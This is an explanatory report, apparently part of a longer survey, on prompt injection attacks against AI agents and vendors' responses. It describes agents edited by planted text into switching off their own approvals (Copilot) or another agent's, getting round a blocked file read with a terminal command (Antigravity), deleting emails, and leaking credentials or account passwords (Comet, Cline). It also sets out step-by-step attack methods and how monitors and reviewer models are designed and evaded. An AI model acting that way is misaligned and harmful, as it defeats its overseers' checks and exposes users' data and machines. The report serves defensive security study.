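- One told the agent to recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill.
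- One had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in a scheme to inflate the price of a new token.

The last two could cheat users without installing malware, so a conventional scanner had little to detect. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, including Koi's software, so both teams have a commercial interest in their findings. However, the maintainers' decision to remove the skills supports Unit 42's account.

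Government bodies also warned the public quickly. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) on 4 February, when the marketplace was only beginning to develop its own scanning. Unit 42 recommended that employers check who had published a skill, read its files line by line and watch where the agent connected. A large security department might manage this, but an employee who installs a skill to save ten minutes will not. Despite the warnings, the marketplace nearly quadrupled in size in the two weeks after Koi's audit.

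### Who could act, and what the cautions achieved

No single organisation could have fixed MCP's problems. The maintainers could have made more of their recommendations binding, though they had no means of enforcing them. Client makers had the most direct control over what users saw and which changes users had to approve. Server makers could limit what an agent read or wrote, as GitHub eventually did. Each group could reasonably hold another responsible. Work on authorisation advanced fastest, partly because everyone agreed on what a correct solution would be.

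OpenClaw's maintainers had fewer excuses for problems with skills, since they ran the marketplace and could remove anything in it. They opened the marketplace without scanning skills but introduced scanning within weeks, much faster than OpenAI had dealt with ChatGPT's image leak. They had less power over the exposed control panels, which belonged to thousands of separate owners.

Written warnings had little effect in either case. Cursor hid a tool's inputs from users five months after MCP's designers recommended showing them. OpenClaw's documentation told owners how to reach the control panel safely, and Cruz noted that Steinberger had warned that the agent was not safe for everyone. Tens of thousands of panels still ended up on the public internet.

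Default settings did more to protect users. Most of the exposed panels that Censys found in January still required a token, which protected owners who had ignored the advice about connections. GitHub's scan for passwords also covered users who had never heard of prompt injection. GitHub's server has a read-only mode that would have stopped Claude from opening the pull request in Invariant's demonstration, but users have to turn it on, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers say about 17 per cent do.

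## Coding agents

Several well-known coding agents at first asked the developer before running a command, a safer default than that of GitHub's server. By 2026 their makers were moving away from this default because users approved almost everything.

A coding agent edits a programmer's files, runs commands and checks the results. It also reads a lot of text by strangers, including bug reports, documentation and other people's code, and MCP servers can bring in more. Its commands normally run with the developer's own permissions, so on an unprotected computer they can read login keys, install software and send files anywhere. An attacker who hijacks the agent may gain control of the whole machine. If the developer publishes software, the attacker may also be able to attack everyone who installs it.

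### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this rule relied on the users being programmers, who could judge what a command would do.

Approval fatigue set in within weeks. Users approved about 93 per cent of the prompts, and the more prompts they saw, the less attention they paid to each. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A later comparison in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is more revealing. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work. They were apparently still willing to scrutinise decisions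 about the project itself.

Many users also changed their settings to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. A sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

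### The August 2025 disclosures

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report on an AI product almost every day. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering 15 named products. Twelve of the products were coding agents: Codex, Cursor, Amp, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Amazon's Kiro and Cline.

The attacks that Willison (2025) summarised in *The Summer of Johann* all started with planted text, but they did their damage in different ways:

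- **Claude Code** asked before running most commands, but Anthropic had approved a few network tools in advance, including ping. Looking up an internet address sends its name to a server that the address's owner can control, so the agent could leak data by putting it in the name.
- **Cursor** could draw diagrams that loaded outside images, which reopened the leak that Rehberger had reported in chatbots two years earlier.
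- **Codex** offered a list of approved sites that included part of Microsoft's cloud where anyone can rent a server.
- **Devin** had no protection against planted commands. An attacker could make it open its machine to connections from the internet.
- **Amp and GitHub Copilot** could edit their own settings to give themselves more power.

Amp's makers fixed the flaws Rehberger reported, and Microsoft fixed the one in Copilot. The Cursor and Claude Code flaws also received CVE numbers. But halfway through the month, Willison found that an "alarming number" of the flaws remained open after 90 or 120 days. He did not name the vendors, but he thought most of these flaws would be hard to fix without making the tools much less useful. Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) lists exposing unresponsive vendors as one purpose of the series, and the paper that followed, *Agentic ProbLLMs*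 (2026), describes responses ranging from rapid fixes to none.

*Takedown* (2025) counts 15 issues reported to the makers of coding agents. Vendors had fixed two, which received CVE numbers, and classed two others as duplicates. They called some of the findings intended behaviour, largely because the user had to set off the attack, for example by asking the agent to search the web or copy a repository. The researchers replied that developers do these things all the time. Excluding every attack that begins with an ordinary request would rule out most indirect prompt injection.

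### How Copilot could switch off its own approvals

Rehberger's Copilot report, CVE-2025-53773, concerned the agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The agent needed approval to run commands but not to write to files in the current project. One of those files could hold the editor's settings, including an experimental option to approve all the agent's actions automatically.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* sets out the attack:

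1. The attacker plants instructions in source code, a web page or a GitHub issue.
2. The developer asks Copilot about that material.
3. Copilot adds one line to the settings file, which turns on automatic approval at once.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's command on the developer's computer.

Rehberger's harmless demonstration opened the calculator, but he also showed Copilot downloading malware that gave an attacker remote control of the computer. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. It also worked with invisible text, though much less reliably, because models often refused to follow the text and VS Code usually flagged the hidden characters.

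Copilot needed permission to run commands, but it could change the rule requiring that permission without asking. A vendor can fix this flaw without improving the model, and Rehberger thought an ordinary design review should have caught it.

He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in its monthly update on 12 August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had also reported it, and Ari Marzuk appears to have found it independently. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation on 13 August but rated the possible technical impact as "total".

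The fix did not cover developers who use several agents on one project. That September, Rehberger showed that one agent could change another's settings. As Willison described, an agent that cannot loosen its own restrictions might therefore get a second agent to do it.

### What GitHub changed in VS Code

GitHub had been looking for the same kind of weakness. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how the company's researcher Michael Stepankin (named by The Stack) tried to make the agent do something harmful without asking the user. One of his test attacks was set to work only on 28 May 2025, a month before Rehberger's report, so Microsoft's statement that it already knew about the issue is credible.

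Stepankin found three ways to do it:

- **Fetching a page.** VS Code asked for approval unless a site was on a trusted list. It checked the address by matching patterns of text, so an attacker's address could pass if it contained GitHub's name in the right place. The agent read the user's GitHub access token from a file and sent it to him.
- **The built-in browser.** This tool was meant for testing websites on the developer's own computer, but it also opened outside sites without asking, so it could leak the same token.
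- **Editing a file.** VS Code let users keep or undo an edit, but it had already saved the file. Stepankin had the agent change the command that started an MCP server, and VS Code ran the new command before he could respond.

VS Code now asks for confirmation before the agent uses either tool to open an address it has not seen before. It also stops the agent from editing files outside the current project, and GitHub said it was adding a confirmation for sensitive files inside the project. These changes count as general controls on the response scale.

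They also add more prompts for users to approve. GitHub did not require approval for every tool call because that would be "tedious", and it lets the agent read project files without asking. For stronger protection, it recommended running the agent in a container, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Better models had not removed the need for this. Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best, but he could still trick it reliably.

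GitHub did not accept every report. In July 2025, Tenable told GitHub that instructions in a filename could hijack Copilot Chat. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* says that GitHub will not fix the problem because it considers Workspace Trust the safeguard against such attacks. This feature restricts the editor until the user declares a project safe. GitHub's decision counts as no change on the response scale. Workspace Trust turns Copilot off in an untrusted project, but a developer who wants the agent's help to inspect unfamiliar code has to trust the project first.

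### Google's "known issues" in Antigravity

Google released its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, after all this had become public. PromptArmor soon showed that a web page disguised as a guide to accounting software could make Antigravity steal a developer's cloud credentials, using instructions hidden in text one pixel high.

Antigravity leaked credentials even though two safeguards worked as designed. Its file reader blocked access to the file that held them, but its model, Gemini, got around this by printing the file with a terminal command. The agent's browser could open only approved sites, but Google's default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it.

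Another researcher reported that Antigravity could leak data through images and said that Google had classed this as "intended behavior". Rehberger publicly described several related flaws on 25 November. Willison noted that by then Google's bug bounty page listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent as "known issues" that Google was working to fix, so it would not pay for reports of them.

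Companies normally decline to pay for reports of flaws they already know about. Google's decision to release the product with a known flaw is harder to defend, because it had dealt with image leaks in Bard and NotebookLM by April 2024. At that point, its response amounted to promising an improvement without changing anything.

### Cline's unanswered warning

Attackers had more to gain from Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, its title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands on the server that handled it.

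Adnan Khan, a security researcher, noticed this within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could use one issue to take control of Cline's releases. The issue's title would tell Claude to install a program, which would run the attacker's code on the server Claude was using. That server could not publish Cline, but it shared a store of reusable files with the server that built a test version every night. The attacker could flood the store until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then substitute altered ones. When the nightly build loaded those files, the attacker could obtain its publishing tokens, which also worked for the main version. Claude followed the instructions in every test that Khan ran on his own copy of the project.

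| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan writes to a Cline developer and then to the chief executive, and neither replies |
| 28 January (UTC) | Someone else files an issue containing planted instructions |
| 7 February | Khan tries again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline removes the automated system within 30 minutes |
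| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working tokens, and he informs Cline |
| 11 February | Cline says it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Someone uses a token that still works to publish Cline 2.3.0 |

Cline had deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line version. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and OSV's advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) both put the unauthorised release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Cline replaced it about eight hours later.

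The release's only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw on the user's computer. The altered package had around 90,000 downloads a week, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. A researcher at Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low, because OpenClaw was not malware and the release did not start it. The attacker could, however, have used the same token to distribute a password stealer.

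Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted issue and showed that the attack on Cline came 12 days before Khan published, so the attacker did not get the idea from that publication. The attacker had probably found Khan's test copy of the project, which was public and contained his trial attacks. Bargury thought the attacker was most likely a bug hunter trying to prove a point, since the same account had probed another company's project the day before.

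Khan could have reduced the risk by keeping his tests private. But Cline had almost four weeks to act between his first report and the attack, and when it later removed the automated system, the work took half an hour. Cline called its own response time "unacceptable". On the response scale, it moved from no change to a feature withdrawn, but only after 39 days and public disclosure.

This was a real attack on a company, and it very probably began with prompt injection. The rest of the attack depended on familiar weaknesses in how projects build and publish software.

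### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider used an access token with excessive permissions in Amazon's build system to add a prompt to an official release of the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, the company's coding assistant. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said an error in the added code had prevented it from running, and the company issued a clean version.

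In the Amazon attack, the prompt was the payload, not the means of getting into Amazon's systems. It would have reached the agent as part of Amazon's own software, so a filter on web pages or issues would not have caught it. At Cline, planted text made it possible to run an ordinary installation command. Better control of publishing tokens would have helped both companies, but only Cline could have prevented its break-in by keeping strangers' text away from an agent that could run commands. The Amazon Q flaws in Rehberger's August series were separate from the Amazon attack.

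### Sandboxes

In October 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network connections a command can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox limits both. An agent with open network access could send out the developer's login keys, and an agent with access to every file could tamper with the system and escape the network limits. The agent can work within these limits without asking for permission.

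The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, which made the remaining ones easier to take seriously. It also limited the damage from attacks that the model failed to recognise. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the built-in version covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers and automatic scripts run outside it unless the user puts the whole program in a container. In any sandbox that allows network access, the agent can still leak what it can read.

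An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic wanted limits that did not depend on anyone's judgement. A researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the employee, a system that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside address would have stopped the theft.

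Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran before the user had agreed to trust a project. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings as it started up, and those settings could include a command to run. Claude Code now waits for the user to answer whether they trust the project before it loads the settings.

### Automatic approval

A sandbox alone cannot handle actions that need the network or other systems. Vendors began to use another model, instead of a person, to approve these actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a trial version of auto mode on 24 March, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August.

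Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defense. One scans web pages, files and other tool output for planted instructions and warns Claude about anything suspicious. The other reviews risky actions before they happen. It sees the user's requests and the action Claude is about to take, but not what Claude has read or how Claude explains its choice. An attacker's text therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and Claude cannot persuade it to approve an action. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

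OpenAI's version, Auto-review, checks an action only when it would take Codex outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to prompt the user about the other three. The old system would have interrupted the user for all 720.

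To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. Each saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and auto mode stopped 89 per cent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better in practice. These differences do less to explain why testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in the session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

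Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 per cent. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for someone who reviewed every action closely, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

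The results for prompt injection looked better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves, and the test is weak evidence of what auto mode added. The effect of a reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

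Within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default, Rehberger had developed an attack on it that he said worked 80 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5. The attack got Claude to download an archive and run an innocent-looking program, which loaded a malicious file from the same archive. In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to shut the malware down, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to login keys or cloud credentials. Willison endorsed this advice.

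Some vendors were still repeating the mistakes of 2025. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) reported a July 2026 disclosure that six coding products shared a way to bypass approvals. In another case disclosed that month, Amazon's Kiro read hidden text on a web page and rewrote its own MCP settings. Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in Copilot almost a year earlier.

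## Computer-use and browser agents

Coding agents work mainly with files and commands. From October 2024, developers also released agents that look at a screen and operate a mouse and keyboard, so any program or website a person can use became a tool. Unlike WebGPT, a 2021 system that could only read the web, these agents can fill in forms, send messages and buy things, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to their email, bank and work systems.

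Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already knew about prompt injection when they released computer-use and browser agents. All three published warnings about their own agents, and Anthropic and OpenAI also published test results, so outside researchers mostly checked whether the safeguards worked.

### Anthropic's computer use

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta in October 2024. Claude receives a screenshot, calculates how many pixels to move the cursor, and sends the click location to the surrounding software. At first it was slow and clumsy. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it scored 14.9 per cent, while people generally score 70 to 75 per cent.

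Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* named prompt injection as a concern, because a screenshot from a computer connected to the internet may contain planted instructions. Anthropic still argued for an early release, saying that its models did not yet need the safeguards it had planned for catastrophic risks and that it preferred to start on the safety problems before adding computer use to a much more dangerous model. This argument depends on safeguards improving at least as fast as the models.

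Anthropic had trained the model to resist injections, but it also told developers to run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the real one), limit its access to sensitive data and the internet, and have a person supervise sensitive tasks (quoted in Willison, 2024). On the response scale, this was a caution to users.

Within days, Rehberger demonstrated the risk with a web page that invited the agent to download a "support tool" and run it. He had not disguised the request. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, reported that Claude did so, first changing the file's permissions on its own so that it would run. The program connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it. If a developer had followed Anthropic's advice and used a virtual machine, the attacker would have controlled only that machine.

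### Operator and ChatGPT agent

In January 2025, OpenAI gave a small group of users access to Operator, an agent that used a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), its report on the safety work, covers 31 prompt injection scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 62 per cent of them with no safeguards, in 47 per cent when OpenAI added warnings to the prompt, and in 23 per cent against the final model. OpenAI picked scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, so these figures do not estimate how often a new attack would work. OpenAI considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning.

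A separate monitor checked the screen and paused Operator if it detected a possible prompt injection. It caught 76 of 77 attacks created by OpenAI's testers and raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 per cent within a day. The earlier rate suggests that the monitor was missing about a fifth of the attacks until OpenAI had seen them.

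OpenAI also restricted what Operator would do, whether or not anyone was attacking it:

- **Confirmations.** The model asked before actions such as buying something or sending an email. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked 92 per cent of the time when it should have.
- **Refusals.** It refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks, with a 94 per cent success rate on test requests.
- **Watch mode.** On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

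According to Willison, in February 2025 Rehberger got Operator to open a Hacker News account that the user was already logged in to, copy the user's private email address and leak it through a text box. Willison was uneasy that Operator stayed logged in to sites between sessions unless the user cleared its cookies.

That July, OpenAI combined Operator, Deep Research, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive into one product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that injections could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once. In tests of the model on its own in the visual browser, it ignored 95 per cent of irrelevant planted instructions, up from 89 per cent for the latest version of Operator. But it resisted only 67 per cent of attacks that required it to fetch private data, down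 from 75 per cent.

OpenAI therefore relied on other limits. It turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, let the terminal fetch only images and certain datasets, and kept watch mode. OpenAI wrote that it might revisit each of these decisions.

### Comet

The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with a built-in assistant. Brave, a rival browser company, examined Comet while developing its own agent and found that an attacker could use a Reddit comment to take over a user's Perplexity account.

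In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe the demonstration. Someone had posted a comment containing instructions and hidden it behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks. The user only had to open the page and press the button to summarise it. Comet's assistant then did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read their email address.
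2. It went to a slightly altered version of Perplexity's address, which the existing login did not cover, and asked for a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the password.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password.

Browsers normally prevent this kind of theft with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website, such as a malicious Reddit page, from reading data on another, such as the visitor's Gmail. The policy did not stop Comet's assistant, which could read both sites as its user could. Comet also passed the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request.

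Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity issued a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed when Brave tested it again on 13 August, and Brave published its findings a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. On the response scale, Perplexity's changes count as an incomplete patch for the reported route.

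On 1 October, Brave reported another prompt injection flaw in Comet. The browser let users ask questions about a screenshot, and its assistant followed instructions written in faint blue on a yellow background, which a person would hardly notice. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib also described a flaw in the Fellou browser. When a user asked Fellou to visit a site, it sent the page's text to the model, which might then follow instructions in that text. Brave had told Fellou about the flaw two months earlier. When Brave published both flaws on 21 October, Willison noted that it was unclear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

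Brave gave Perplexity 26 days before disclosing the first flaw and 20 before disclosing the second, much less than the 45 days that CERT/CC allows by default. Brave also competes with Perplexity. But Perplexity's quick first fix suggests that it took the report seriously, and the failed retest was a reason to tell users.

Brave recommended that browsers separate the user's request from page content, check each proposed action against the request, require approval for sensitive actions, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of these recommendations in its Atlas browser. Brave may well have influenced Atlas, but OpenAI's Operator already had confirmations and watch mode six months before Brave reported anything to Perplexity.

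### Claude for Chrome

Within a week of Brave's first post, Anthropic announced an extension that let Claude operate the Chrome browser. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported a test of 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. Claude worked in an autonomous mode, without its usual stops for approval. In one case, an email claiming to be from the employer's security team asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them.

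Without new safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic then improved Claude's instructions, blocked some categories of website and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious text. These changes reduced the rate to 11.2 per cent. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as invisible form fields and commands in a tab's title, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero. Anthropic had worked on those four types in particular, so this result is a poor guide to how well the safeguards stop other types of attack.

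Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic did not recommend the autonomous mode, and by default Claude asked the user before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. Asking first would have stopped some of the attacks, provided the user read the request.

Anthropic also thought the extension was not ready for everyone, and said it had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. It limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan and kept Claude off financial, adult and piracy sites. On the response scale, this counts as delaying a feature, which Anthropic did because of its own measurements.

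In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The company had switched to a tougher test, in which an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. About 1 per cent of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* said this rate was still a "meaningful risk".

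A later test showed how much such a figure depends on the attacks. Anthropic hired professional testers to write stronger attacks, and 16.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded against the same model with the November 2025 probes, which scan web content for injections. The probes barely helped, as 17.6 per cent succeeded without them. Newer models did much better. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported a rate of 3.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on its own. With probes and a classifier that checked Claude's actions, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

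In late April 2026, the security company LayerX found a weakness in Claude's extension that none of these tests had covered. Other browser extensions could give Claude orders because Claude's extension trusted anything from the claude.ai website without checking which program had sent it. Anthropic responded in May by allowing outside programs to start only nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

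Manifold Security reported on 21 May that a malicious extension could still start those tasks by faking a click. Chrome records whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension did not check. By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. With "Act without asking" turned on, the task ran immediately. Manifold demonstrated the fake click but did not show stolen data reaching an attacker.

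The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July, eight releases later, and found that the flaw remained, although Manifold had proposed a one-line fix. The restriction to nine tasks was a worthwhile general control, but Manifold's report had led to no change by mid-July.

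By late August, Anthropic had released the extension on every paid plan, with the same automatic approval as Claude Code's auto mode. Users had to change a setting to approve actions themselves. A faked click makes the attacker's task look like the user's request, so if the flaw was still there, a classifier that compared actions with the request would have been unlikely to block them.

### ChatGPT Atlas

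OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for Mac on 21 October 2025, the day Brave published the second set of flaws it had found. Paying users could turn on an agent mode. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs. It also could not access saved passwords or ChatGPT's memories. OpenAI added that these limits did not "eliminate every risk".

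Willison, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the main defence against injection seemed to be a user watching the agent constantly. The next day OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, answered such concerns in a long post. He wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and money on it. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, went through the post point by point:

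| OpenAI's measure | Willison's reply |
|---|---|
| A model trained to ignore malicious instructions, with overlapping safeguards | This risks a false sense of security, because a determined attacker will find a way through |
| Rapid detection and blocking of attack campaigns | A real advantage of a central service, but no help to the first victims |
| Logged-out mode, in which the agent cannot use the user's accounts | "Very smart", and already a proven approach |
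| Logged-in mode, recommended for narrow tasks on trusted sites | This puts an unfair burden on users to make security decisions |
| Watch mode, which pauses on sensitive sites if the user leaves the tab | It did not activate when he tried GitHub and an online bank |

Stuckey said OpenAI wanted people to eventually trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Willison objected that a colleague faces consequences for abusing that trust.

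Atlas also asked for confirmation before many important actions, but like many ChatGPT plugins, it relied on the model to ask. Logged-out mode does not depend on the model in this way, because even a hijacked agent has no access to the user's accounts. However, the agent also cannot do tasks that require an account, such as answering email.

Researchers soon manipulated Atlas with text hidden in a Google document and with a link placed on the clipboard, according to Fortune (2025). A week after the launch, OpenAI gave the agent a clipboard separate from the user's, probably in response. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington study, later demonstrated that one site could steal data from another through Atlas's agent. The study also found that Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini met the conditions for such a theft if an injection succeeded.

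### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a language model to attack Atlas. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the attacker develops an injection:

1. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
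2. The simulator works out how the browser agent would respond to it.
3. The attacker receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection.
4. After several rounds, it commits to a final version.

OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human testers nor outside reports had described.

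In OpenAI's example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read the email and followed its instructions, sending the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, gave it to all Atlas users, and changed other safeguards. This is a general control because it targets whole families of attacks, but OpenAI didn't publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the changes. It expected to keep finding attacks, and wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

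OpenAI also advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to deal with all their email. This advice is sensible, but the user in OpenAI's own example had made a specific, ordinary request.

### Google's design for Chrome

Google published its security design for Chrome's agent on 8 December 2025, before releasing the agent widely. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) assumes that the model planning the work is vulnerable to injection because it reads web pages. Google therefore added controls around that model.

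One check is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can reject it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page's unfiltered content, so an attacker's text cannot reach it directly. Anthropic's equivalent check in Chrome is more exposed because, according to Anthropic's safety guide, it has access to the latest screenshot, which may include the attacker's text. The screenshot presumably helps it judge what a click would do, which a critic with less information may misjudge.

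Another control, Agent Origin Sets, restores some of the separation between websites that agents had removed. For each task, Chrome limits which sites the agent may read and which it may also click or type on. An agent making a shopping list might read a recipe site but type only on a supermarket's. The component that approves sites does not receive web content either. In an attack like the one on Comet, it should not approve Gmail for a task that involves summarising a Reddit page.

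Origin Sets offer little protection when the malicious text and the private data are on the same site. An agent that sorts someone's Gmail needs permission to read and act there, so the critic would have to detect that deleting every message was not part of the task. Google also launched with a simpler version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. The company planned to adjust the system after seeing how much it hindered users.

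Chrome also restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, scans each page for injections, and asks the user before opening banking or medical sites on a fixed list. The agent needs permission to log in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Parker says only that the agent "will try to" stop before making a purchase or sending a message. Google offered researchers up to $20,000 for breaking these boundaries. It did not publish an attack success rate, so nobody can compare its results with Anthropic's.

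### Calls to block AI browsers

The same month, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks, and said that companies with little tolerance for risk might need a longer ban. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, Gartner objected that the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security. Besides prompt injection, it worried that agents might enter passwords on fake sites, send company data to AI providers or book the wrong flights, and that employees might have an agent complete their security training.

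Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 agreed that the risks were poorly understood but said that blanket bans rarely last. He preferred to assess each service and allow some. Either policy is easier to carry out than telling each employee to be careful, because a company can enforce it on its own computers, but neither protects people using these browsers at home.

### Limits kept, loosened and made optional

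In December 2025, OpenAI warned users about broad requests involving email. In February 2026, it made Atlas's agent more persistent at tedious work and gave the example of going through hundreds of emails. This doesn't strictly conflict with the warning, since extracting a list from emails is narrower than acting on them, but an agent that reads hundreds of emails will see text from many more strangers.

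OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the new browser experience supports downloading files and logging in to accounts. Atlas's agent could not download files at launch. OpenAI presented the move as offering a more capable product, so the shutdown does not count as a withdrawal prompted by a warning.

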